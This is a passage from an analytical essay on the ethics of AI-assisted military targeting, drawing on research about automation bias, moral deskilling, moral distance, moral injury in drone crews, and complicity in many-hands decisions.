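Over-reliance on a program can lead to wrong answers, but Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that it is also a moral fault, and they distinguish two forms. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the program without looking at accessible evidence against it, as when an officer never opens the page with the pharmacy's address. In strong automation bias, the operator has seen that evidence, and may even have reached the opposite conclusion, but follows the program anyway, as when an officer reads the address, thinks "these could be customers", and approves the strike only because the program is usually right.

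Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence. The strong form is stranger, and sceptics might doubt that it happens. One example Jovchevski and colleagues give is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count all 38 as overtrust, but some may not be, because even the best policy for using a good adviser produces some bad switches. Still, the bad switches outnumbered the good ones, so by that count the experts would have done better to keep their own answers.

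Their central moral argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces keep a person in the decision so that someone weighs the reasons for and against killing this particular human being.
2. An officer who sees evidence that the program is wrong, and follows it merely because it is usually right, does not weigh those reasons.
3. So she fails in her duty, even if the man turns out to be a fighter.

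They even hold that a mistaken death from this kind of deference is more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous weapon. Commanders who use an autonomous weapon have at least openly handed the decision to a machine, whereas an officer who defers was supposed to exercise judgement and didn't.

The first premise comes from the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because a machine can't appreciate the value of the life it takes. But a man wrongly placed on the target list would probably prefer an accurate process in which nobody thought about him to a thoughtful one that was more likely to kill him. So the duty to judge can't be the only thing that matters, and a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

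The second premise also has a problem. If a program is right 96% of the time in cases like this one, its output is strong evidence about the man. The officer can reasonably give it a lot of weight, but she goes wrong if she never asks whether the pharmacy explains the calls, or whether the program had information about the pharmacy. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably does much better than people and people cannot check its output in a reasonable time. They also allow an officer to follow a doubtful recommendation after thinking it through, as long as she can justify the decision as her own. So the fault they identify is the fairly narrow one of letting a program's general record cancel a specific reason for doubt.

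They add that the officer's autonomy suffers. In their example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked for years. He thinks it is probably not benign, but acts against that belief and discharges the patient because the system labelled it benign. They admit that this doesn't describe someone who was undecided or who thought the system was the better judge. For the man on a target list, the officer's autonomy matters mainly because her independent judgement may be his last protection.

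People also defer to systems they don't trust, which is different from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were very reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An officer does something similar when she approves a name she doubts because rejecting it would mean writing a long explanation. Her fault seems worse than that of an officer who trusts the system, since she sees the danger and lets someone else bear it.

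### Blame for a bias one does not notice

The officer doesn't notice her automation bias because the recommendation looks right to her. She could argue that nobody should blame her for a tendency she didn't know she had and couldn't control.

The argument is sound for the tendency itself, but people would be blaming her for what she did. She can notice that a report is six years old without noticing her bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right training for the role could recognise, with full effort, that it conflicts with the program's output. Evidence doesn't count if it is in a database she can't open or if reaching it would place an unreasonable burden on her. For the same reason, they refuse to attribute the reported deaths in Gaza to automation bias to the extent that reviewers had too little time to verify anything. They describe those cases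 as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, which puts the blame largely on the people who organised the work.

People also have some control over this tendency. In research by Skitka and colleagues that the paper cites, people made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. If people rely on a machine less when they expect to answer for the result, their reliance is not entirely involuntary.

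An officer may also be to blame because of an earlier choice. If she has learned about automation bias, she can guard against it by writing down her own answer before she looks at the score, or by checking how long it has been since she last rejected a name. If she does neither, she is partly to blame for failing to notice the bias. An officer nobody warned has a better excuse.

A reviewing officer can't detect a bias alone, because a bias is a pattern across many decisions. The researchers could see the pathologists' bad switches only because they knew the right answers and counted. An officer who never learns what happened to the people she approved can't do that, but her commander can order a test. She is therefore to blame if she ignores a warning sign in a file, while a commander who never checks how often reviewers follow bad advice is to blame for leaving the pattern hidden.

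### The freedom to spare a lawful target

The case for deferring to a program would be strongest if it made no mistakes, so that everyone it named was a fighter whom the law allows an army to attack. Even then, the officer would only have reason to accept its identification of fighters, and she would still have to decide whether to kill them.

The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) builds a theory on this gap, using an example from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but didn't, partly because he had come to shoot Fascists, and a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature.

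In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky think a soldier's choice to hold fire has value whatever prompts it, even a whim. It lets soldiers step outside the role the war has given them, and it lets the people they aim at hope to be spared. They describe the law as an upper limit on the harm armies may do. Armies usually do less harm than the law allows, and that difference makes war more humane. An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would eliminate the difference by turning permission to attack into an instruction.

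They don't think this argument generally applies to decision-support systems. An officer who accepts a recommendation defers to the program about whether the target is lawful, but she can still decline to attack. They think even a choice made under heavy pressure is enough, because the law holds soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under such pressure.

That seems too generous when the officer is working through a list. Orwell spared the man because he saw him. A reviewer sees a name, a score and a summary of the evidence that he is a fighter. Nothing there would move her to let him live, so she has little basis for using the choice she formally has. Her superiors may also limit that choice. The laws of war don't oblige her to attack, but a commander can order her to, and the question then is whether she should obey the order.

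Shereshevsky also sees a threat in the number of targets, because software could weaken the restraint that came from limited capacity and let destruction grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. He presents this as a theoretical argument. Having more targets could also change which decisions individual officers have to justify. A staff with two targets a week can ask what each man's death would achieve, but a staff with 50 a day is likely to attack by default, so an officer who wants to spare someone has to explain why.

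Shereshevsky and Shany discuss stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on targeting software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. They concede that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. They also leave open whether armies that deeply hate their enemy would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find.

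### Vengeance and prejudice

The freedom that lets soldiers act on pity also lets them act on hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky cite Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar who analysed signature strikes. He argues that anyone who counts human compassion as an argument against accurate machines must also count the occasions when soldiers show none and kill civilians on purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves name anger, hate and vengeance as possible reasons for the very high number of civilian deaths in Gaza.

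An army can let a reviewer reject any of the program's recommendations while forbidding her to add a name or raise the permitted number of civilian deaths. An officer who wants revenge can't use the power to reject to kill someone the program hasn't named.

That rule is less effective against prejudice, which can also work through selective mercy. Suppose officers spare 20 out of every 100 lawful targets from one community and none from another. Every killing is lawful, yet the second community bears a greater risk for no good reason. The army could detect this by recording rejections and discourage it by asking officers for their reasons. Asking for reasons fits badly with the idea that even a whim has value, but fairness is a better guide when a whim consistently favours the same people. An officer also has to consider that a man she spares may kill someone the next day.

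Deferring to the software would not keep vengeance out of targeting. Somebody chooses the threshold for putting a person on the target list and the number of civilians who may die in each strike. Staff who want revenge can choose those settings accordingly, and reviewers who defer will then apply them to thousands of people. Deference moves discretion from many officers to a few, which is safer only if those few are fairer and someone is overseeing them.

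### Practised judgement and moral deskilling

Habitual deference may also erode an officer's moral skills through lack of practice, a loss the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling." She compares it to the way machinists and artisans lost their skills when automation took over the work that had kept them in practice.

Ringquist and Thompson apply this concern to officers who use AI, drawing on Aristotle. He distinguished technical skill, the ability to make things by following rules, from practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. He also held that people acquire good character by practice, becoming just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. If so, an officer who keeps adopting a program's answers is forming a habit of not deliberating. Ringquist and Thompson think this can happen even when the program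 improves her decisions. They don't want officers to shun AI, though, and say that routinely ignoring useful tools may show a lack of prudence.

If deferring erodes an officer's judgement, the argument for deference is weaker, because deferring would help to make its second premise true. In the example with 50 unusual files, the officer's judgement was worth using because she was right 80% of the time and the program only 57%. If years of deferring lowered her accuracy to 57% too, her judgement would be no better than the program's. Someone could then cite her poor record as proof that she should always defer.

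The argument assumes that reviewing files without AI trains an officer's judgement, which is doubtful. People improve at judging only if they find out how their judgements turned out. An officer who approves strikes by hand for a year and never learns who died may become faster and more confident without judging any better. It is also unclear which skill she would lose by relying on AI. Reading call records is a technical skill, and a program that did it for her might leave her more time to decide whether a strike was worth the harm it would cause. Whether she used the time that way would depend on her commander, who might ask for more strikes instead.

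Ringquist and Thompson provide no measurements of moral deskilling, and they decline to judge whether it affected Israeli officers in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues say researchers have documented that people lose skills through automation in fields such as aviation and medicine. That makes moral deskilling plausible, though reading a scan is a different skill from knowing when to show mercy. Whether or not moral deskilling occurs, Ringquist and Thompson's practical advice is sensible. They want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI, partly because officers may sometimes have to plan without it.

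### Cadets after three months with an adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment so far. Over three months, 62 American military cadets (average age 19) worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre as part of a course. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

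At the end, each cadet faced a dilemma about an imaginary war and had five options. These ranged from letting all the soldiers die (about 6 million deaths) to letting all the civilians die (about 4 million), with three options that split the deaths between the two groups. The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

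| | Human adviser | Robot adviser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Changed after the first advice | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Almost half of the cadets followed an adviser's recommendation to change a judgement about millions of lives, and nearly all of them changed it again when the adviser reversed the recommendation. The robot and human advisers had about the same influence, though the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Most cadets gave moral reasons for their choices, and few said they were simply doing as they were told. Their reasons changed with the advice. They wrote more about total deaths after the first recommendation and more about protecting civilians after the second. Some in the robot group distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals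 of a computer."

About half of the 30 ended up where they had begun. Across all the cadets, 19 were more protective of civilians in their last choice than in their first, and only one was less so. Many cadets seem to have leaned towards protecting civilians already, and the second recommendation seems to have given them a reason to return to their first choice or make a more protective one. But all of them heard the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some of the change may have come from being asked again.

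The study measured how the cadets responded to advice, not whether they had lost skill by relying on it. Tossell and colleagues recorded all three choices, including the cadets' unaided ones, only after the three months of teamwork, and no group had worked without an adviser, so nobody knows whether the unaided choices had got better or worse. The dilemma also has no agreed right answer, so a change of mind can't count as a loss of skill. A cadet who changes his mind on hearing a point he had overlooked may be showing good judgement.

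To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test officers' unaided judgement, assign some of them at random to work without the software, and test everyone again without it months later. The test cases would need defensible answers, such as files in which a careful reader should spot that a lawful-looking target is a clinic. Since the skill includes seeing what matters, the researchers should also ask which facts the officers noticed before they decided.

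## Moral distance and moral injury

An officer may notice different things in a file depending on whether the person in it seems real to her. Moral distance is anything, physical or mental, that weakens a person's sense that their act harms another human being. Writers on war have long believed that it makes killing easier. Targeting software could increase it, because a reviewer may know the target only as a score. People disagree about whether the software will protect the reviewer from lasting harm or cause it.

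### Four kinds of distance

Physical distance is the easiest kind of distance to measure. In *On Killing* (1995), the retired US Army psychologist Dave Grossman ranked ways of killing by how strongly people resist them. Resistance is high in hand-to-hand fighting, falls with the bayonet, the pistol and the rifle, and is lowest for artillery and bomber crews. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that Grossman found many refusals at close quarters but almost none among people firing from far away. She compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when the victim was nearby and in view, and only 35% when he was out of contact.

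Grossman's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because artillery and bomber crews also work in teams, and he lists group pressure and authority among the things that make killing easier. Milgram's experiments are better evidence, though they involved civilians and fake shocks.

Emotional distance comes from how the killer thinks and talks about the victim. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* quotes James McCudden, a British fighter pilot who shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards in 1918. McCudden wrote about "the Hun" and "a mass of flying wreckage" but did not mention the deaths of the crew. He was close enough to see pieces of wood fall off the fuselage, but his language distanced him emotionally from the men he killed. Cummings accepts that police officers and doctors need some emotional distance to do their jobs.

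Bureaucratic distance comes from dividing a killing into many small tasks. The analyst updates an entry, the reviewer approves a name, and the weapon crew enters coordinates, so each can think of the killing as someone else's act.

Software adds distance by turning a person into data. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, writes that it is easier to push the button when the other person appears as information or "a dot on a screen". He thinks the effect is more than a loss of sympathy. If the system has already tagged a man as a target, the operator sees him from the start as something to be killed. She may never see him as someone's father, and so may have no reluctance to overcome.

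These kinds of distance can vary separately. An intelligence officer may work an hour's drive from a man on his target list and know only the man's algorithmic score, while a drone pilot on another continent may watch a target's children play.

### The interface as a moral buffer

Cummings calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do with it. She distinguishes this from what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people switch off their self-censure to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is part of the tool or procedure. It can make disengagement easier, and a well-meaning user may not notice it.

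One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who follows it can tell herself that the computer decided to turn off life support. The designers meant it only for consultation, but Cummings worries that overworked staff will come to treat a usually accurate recommendation as the default. She also describes a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks such a graphic could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

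The evidence for the moral buffer is limited. Cummings cites interviews with 29 computing students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, so even people who understand the technology may shift some responsibility onto it. But she didn't compare planners who used the tool with planners who didn't, and nobody knows whether the dog in its interface changed any decisions.

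The worry is older than modern AI. Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1956 described computers that take over decisions as "electronic conscience automatons". He pictured the human standing aside, pleased to be relieved of the burden.

### Killing as a routine

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more concerned with the organisation around the screen. They argue that systematic killing degrades its victims, by reducing them to categories, and also weakens the moral agency of the people who carry it out. They use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in his work on mass violence:

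- Authorization: an authority approves the violence, and people feel that its goals override ordinary morality.
- Routinization: the work becomes a series of repeated tasks, which leaves fewer moments for anyone to ask whether it is right.
- Dehumanization: people stop regarding the victims as human, so moral restraints no longer seem to apply to them.

Renic and Schwarz apply this to autonomous weapons, but all three processes can also occur when a person approves every strike. The reports about Lavender fit them well, since they describe general approval from above, dozens of names a day and a score for each name.

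None of this requires AI. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and Renic and Schwarz quote a medic, Wayne Smith, who said that the body count led to "a real incentivizing of death". A command that counts approved targets per day could create the same incentive. Routine can also protect people, for example when a checklist requires every reviewer to look for children near the target. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic methods aren't always harmful, and they don't equate autonomous weapons with the genocides they discuss. Their historical cases show how badly systematic killing can go, but we can't tell from them how often targeting software will have that effect.

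### Does distance make killing easier?

The most direct testimony that algorithmic targeting creates moral distance comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender. The officer told Abraham, in an account The Guardian also reported, that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and said: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The work may have felt less like killing because no human being had picked the victim. But the officer also reported having more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier, so the machine may have made the work easier because the officer didn't trust angry, bereaved people to choose targets fairly. Both explanations may be true. Either way, this is one person's account of a feeling, and it doesn't show that the officer approved more strikes than he or she would have without the program.

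Drone crews are the best evidence against the claim that physical distance creates moral distance. Lee conducted 90 interviews with people in the Royal Air Force's Reaper community, who flew armed drones over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from bases in Nevada and Lincolnshire. They had watched some targets for days, weeks or even months. Lee estimates that the camera at full resolution gave them roughly the view that the First World War fighter pilot James McCudden had from 100 yards. One sensor operator had spent three days on a school trip, helping children to canoe and abseil. Eighteen hours after he got home, he was at work watching someone behead a prisoner, and could do nothing to stop it.

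Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, calls this a "paradox of distance". In *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026), he imagines an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children soccer in the evening. The operator later takes part in the strike that kills the man. Lee cites Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, who argue that the relevant distance is cognitive and shrinks as the picture gets sharper and the crew watches for longer.

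Coeckelbergh uses the term "empathic bridging" for the way the cameras that armies use to find targets also let crews imagine the lives of the people they watch. This sometimes leads to mercy. A video from the University of Portsmouth describes a crew that had legal authority to kill a Taliban fighter who was laying a roadside bomb. He was dozens of miles from home in freezing weather, with his young son. The crew refused to fire because night was falling and the boy would probably have died of exposure without him, a risk that a targeting score for the father would not have shown.

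Watching people can lead operators to empathise with them, but Coeckelbergh admits that this empathic bridging does not generally stop operators from killing. The American drone programme also put a great deal of distance between analysts and targets. Renic and Schwarz quote an intelligence source who said of the people it hunted, "They're just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a phone number. The source said that after a while the trackers stopped using the target's name. The same programme could include these analysts and pilots who had come to know a target's family.

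Physical distance therefore explains less than Grossman's ranking suggests. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people find it easier to kill someone when they perceive little of him as a person. A reviewer working through a list is much more like the analyst than the pilot, so the experience of drone crews gives little reason to expect her to hesitate.

Coeckelbergh suggests that distance may also reduce responsibility, because people who kill from afar don't fully know what they are doing. He assumes that moral knowledge requires feeling and imagination as well as facts. But an officer who reads that a strike will probably kill a man's wife and three children knows the most important fact about the strike, whatever he feels, although distance may explain why he didn't hesitate.

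### Can coldness prevent revenge?

If the Lavender officer was right to distrust grieving soldiers, some emotional detachment might save lives. Soldiers have often murdered civilians out of rage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argues for unmanned systems partly on the ground that engineers can design them without emotions that cloud judgement or lead to anger.

Renic and Schwarz reply that people have also carried out some of history's worst killing without passion, as a matter of administration. A more dispassionate process may prevent an enraged platoon from massacring a village, but it also removes the pity that stopped the Reaper crew.

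Arkin's argument is stronger for a soldier on patrol than for a reviewer who can only accept or reject names. An angry reviewer is dangerous mainly because she may not look for reasons to reject a name. A calmer reviewer might look harder, or might approve names just as quickly because nothing about them troubles her. Nobody has published a comparison of angry and calm reviewers.

### Orders and the sense of agency

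Being under orders may have a similar effect to distance. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) tested how orders affect the feeling of being the author of one's acts and their consequences. This "sense of agency" differs from moral agency, since someone can lack the feeling and still be able to recognise and act on moral reasons.

People tend to flatter themselves when asked directly about their sense of agency, so one study measured it indirectly, through estimates of the delay between a key press and a tone. People judge this delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when they do not. In an earlier experiment with civilians, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 milliseconds after an order.

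In the new experiments, men in Belgium sat facing each other in pairs, and one of them could press a key that gave the other a real, painful electric shock. In one condition, he chose freely whether to give a shock on each of 60 trials, and earned five cents for every shock. In the other, an experimenter told him each time whether to give one, and ordered about 30 shocks for the same payment. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each key press, whether or not there was a shock, and the man who had pressed the key estimated the delay. The men also swapped roles, so each knew how the shocks felt. The researchers recorded the brain's response to the tone as a sign of how strongly each man processed the result of his act.

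The first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. As expected, civilians judged the delay to be shorter when they had chosen freely. The cadets' estimates hardly differed between free choices and orders. In both groups, the brain response was weaker under orders, and whether an army captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders made no difference.

The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets who had reached the rank of lieutenant, and 27 privates. The senior cadets and the privates had served for about five years.

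| Group | Shorter delay estimates after free choices than after orders? | Brain response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students (first study) | Yes | Weaker under orders |
| Junior cadets (both studies) | No | Weaker under orders |
| Senior cadets | Yes | Strong in both conditions |
| Privates | No | Weak in both conditions |

Caspar and colleagues suggest that working in a strict hierarchy reduces the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may restore it by teaching accountability. They found no sign that the army had kept the cadets with the strongest sense of agency, since those who stayed had a weaker one than those who left.

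This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. In the first study, the researchers tested the cadets at the very start of their training, when the army had had little time to change them. They also rescaled each man's estimates around his own average, so the figures show how much an order changed his sense of agency but are poor evidence of how strong that sense was. A cadet who felt fully in control in both conditions could look much like one who felt little control in either. The brain responses avoid this problem, but the senior cadets had far more education than the privates, and education can also affect such responses. The researchers didn't follow anyone through training, so they can't show that training caused the differences.

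If the interpretation is right, a junior reviewer may feel that an approval isn't really his own act even when he is free to refuse. The experiment can't show whether a stronger sense of agency would make him more likely to refuse, because almost none of the participants disobeyed. It also tested orders from a person, and a program's recommendation may have a different effect.

### Moral injury, trauma and regret

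Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed what one believes to be wrong. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) compares two influential accounts. Brett Litz and colleagues count "learning about" such acts as a cause, so a reviewer could suffer moral injury months later, on discovering that a strike she approved had killed a family. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, defined moral injury as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. His definition would fit the case of an officer whose superiors assured her that someone had checked the target list when nobody had.

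Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a separate diagnosis, and Shay thought it mainly described people who had adapted to mortal danger and couldn't stop reacting as if they were still in it. Flashbacks, constant alertness and a strong startle response are typical of PTSD, while shame, sorrow and alienation are more typical of moral injury. Both can involve guilt and a loss of trust, and one person can have both. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately in 1,940 Swedish veterans.

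Guilt is the feeling of having done wrong, and it may be justified. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a different feeling, agent-regret, using the example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander will be sorry that the child died, but the driver will feel something more because he killed the child. We would think something was wrong with him if he shrugged it off. Alexander quotes another philosopher, David Sussman, who thinks that other people should excuse the driver but that he shouldn't easily excuse himself.

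Agent-regret is appropriate for an officer who checked a file properly and was deceived, while an officer who knowingly approved the same man as a target without a proper check has good reason to feel guilty. A chaplain who tells both of them that they did nothing wrong will be right about the first officer but wrong about the second.

Moral injury requires neither fault nor a mistake. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* points out that a killing may be permissible under just-war principles and still violate the operator's own standards. Someone can also do a serious wrong and suffer no moral injury.

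### Surveys of drone crews

Drone crews are the closest group with good figures, though most of these concern PTSD rather than moral injury. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) found that 4.3% of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators surveyed reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 10% to 18% of other military personnel. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) cites other Air Force surveys in which 6.2% met the criteria and 10.7% reported high distress.

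Nelson and colleagues examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Clinicians had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators (about 93 people) and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower. The operators were less likely to have been screened for PTSD, so clinicians may have missed some cases, although the researchers took screening into account. Army drone operators mostly do reconnaissance and surveillance, so many of those in the study may never have killed anyone.

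The result also depends on whom researchers compare with the crews. Alexander cites one study that found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft, and a review that reported more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), a small Israeli study, found average depression and anxiety scores below the diagnostic cut-offs among 41 operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes.

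Killing may not be drone crews' main source of stress. In an Air Force survey of more than 800 crew members, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots described high operational stress. The researchers linked it more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. A British survey, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, found potentially hazardous drinking in 41% of respondents, which could be due to either schedules or combat.

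The most relevant work on moral injury is recent. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 370 members of drone units about moral injury and the kinds of combat events they had experienced remotely. Events that involved noncombatants, or that left people feeling responsible, were most strongly linked to moral injury. Exposure to such events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders. Support from leaders was mainly associated with a weaker sense of betrayal.

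Colon Rivera and colleagues don't give a rate of moral injury. Their questionnaire mainly asks whether people have experienced events that violated their moral beliefs, not whether they suffered lasting harm, and people with the worst experiences may already have left the force. But the link with felt responsibility is important for targeting software, which could either weaken that feeling or leave people feeling responsible when they had little control.

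### Will AI protect people from moral injury?

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, presumes that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines bore the burden of killing. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues treat this as an ethical reason to use such weapons. The reasoning is that people suffer moral injury over what they believe they did or allowed, and someone who leaves the decision to a machine will feel he did less. The experiment by Faas and colleagues offers some support, since participants who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash.

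Even if the prediction is right, the outcome isn't entirely good. An officer who feels nothing after wrongly approving a man's death is better off than one who suffers, but the harm to the man is the same, and the officer has less reason to check the next file. Scharre himself asks what sort of people we would become if we handed the moral burden of war to machines.

Kirkpatrick described the opposite danger to Campbell, saying that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". The officer who told Abraham that he was only a "stamp of approval" may have been in that position. His approval counted as a human decision, but he had time to contribute almost nothing to it. After a mistaken strike, others could still hold him responsible and blame him, and he could still feel guilty.

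Alexander, a US Navy officer, calls his version of this danger "moral enmeshment". He argues that people who work closely with a machine may come to feel morally responsible for what it does, even when they didn't make the final decision. He takes part of the idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who thought that a person and a tool form a single "collective" when they pursue a goal together. Alexander also points to bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, mourned the ones that were destroyed and sometimes risked their lives to protect them.

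Grief for robots is weak support for Alexander's conclusion, because grieving for a machine isn't the same as feeling guilty about what it did. People also seem unlikely to grieve for a ranked list of targets. A better comparison is Williams's truck driver, who feels responsible for a death he couldn't prevent. Alexander writes about weapons that attack without a final human decision, but his argument seems stronger for decision-support software, where an officer approved the strike and will remember doing so.

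Both predictions could come true, for different people or at different times. Two men who took part in the bombing of Hiroshima were both far from the people who died, but they reacted differently. Captain William Parsons, who armed the bomb, said that he "felt no particular emotion about it". Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a relatively minor role, later became a psychiatric patient and felt immense guilt.

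No study has measured moral injury from AI-assisted targeting. Alexander wrote in 2025 that the only data on new military technology and moral distress came from drone crews, and in September 2026 Kirkpatrick called AI's effect on moral injury an open question. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the US defence authorization act for 2026 requires a study of PTSD, moral injury and other conditions among drone operators and intelligence support staff. The study could include people who review targets, but it will measure AI's effect only if the researchers ask who used targeting software and how much power they had to reject its recommendations.

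A survey may also come too early. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks people who kill from afar may not come to terms with it until long after their service, if ever. When surveyed, a reviewer who approved dozens of names a day may not yet know who any of those people were.

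## Complicity in a system one does not control

Many people contribute to a strike without approving one. The examples used to train Lavender to recognise militants included some Palestinian civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024). Whoever chose those examples may never have seen a name on the resulting list. The officer who sets the threshold, the uniformed engineer who maintains the model and the lawyer who clears the procedure also affect the whole list, but other people decide what to do with it. If they share responsibility for a wrongful attack, it is usually through complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that others plan or carry out.

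### What counts as complicity

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) places complicity between joint wrongdoing and mere association. People who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their work, gives the example of a bank robbery, in which even the lookout and the getaway driver are principals. People who are merely associated with a wrong, such as someone who pardons it years later, have no effect on it.

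Suppose a commander and his operations officer plan to bomb a house they know holds only civilians. They commit that wrong jointly. An engineer who knows of the plan and keeps the targeting software running for them is complicit. An officer from another unit who shares their quarters merely associates with them, though he becomes complicit if his silence encourages them to do it again.

A person can help cause harm without being complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) holds that people are complicit only if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong, know of the wrong, and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing to it. A surveyor whose old map was used to guide a bomb helped cause the resulting deaths, but she isn't complicit because she had no way of knowing that. An engineer who meets these conditions can be complicit even if she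 hates the plan.

Complicity also requires somebody else to do wrong. Suppose an analyst carelessly labels a clinic as a barracks, and everyone after him checks the file properly but can't detect the mistake. He is not an accomplice, because the others did nothing wrong. He is still to blame for his own negligence, perhaps more than an accomplice would be.

Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low bar for complicity. According to a review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs*, they want people to recognise early that they have "a case to answer", though some of those people will have a good answer.

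### The problem of many hands

An Israeli airstrike in Lebanon hit a family's car and killed a woman and three girls aged 10, 12 and 14. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that people in the target room would have decided to strike, but that the error could have happened at any point. Faulty information could have flagged the wrong house, for example, or the crew could have hit the wrong vehicle.

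In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) uses "the problem of many hands" to describe cases where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. Blaming everyone equally, for instance, treats an analyst who objected the same as one who didn't.

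In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) instead asks whether each person was a cause of the outcome and acted without ignorance or compulsion. An official can be responsible for a mistake he didn't foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody in the Lebanon case was responsible for "the deaths of the family" as a whole, but one person may have been responsible for an outdated address and another for not looking at who got into the car.

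Braham and van Hees distinguish fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of an outcome, from a void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome at all. Investigators who find no single culprit may therefore be wrong to conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

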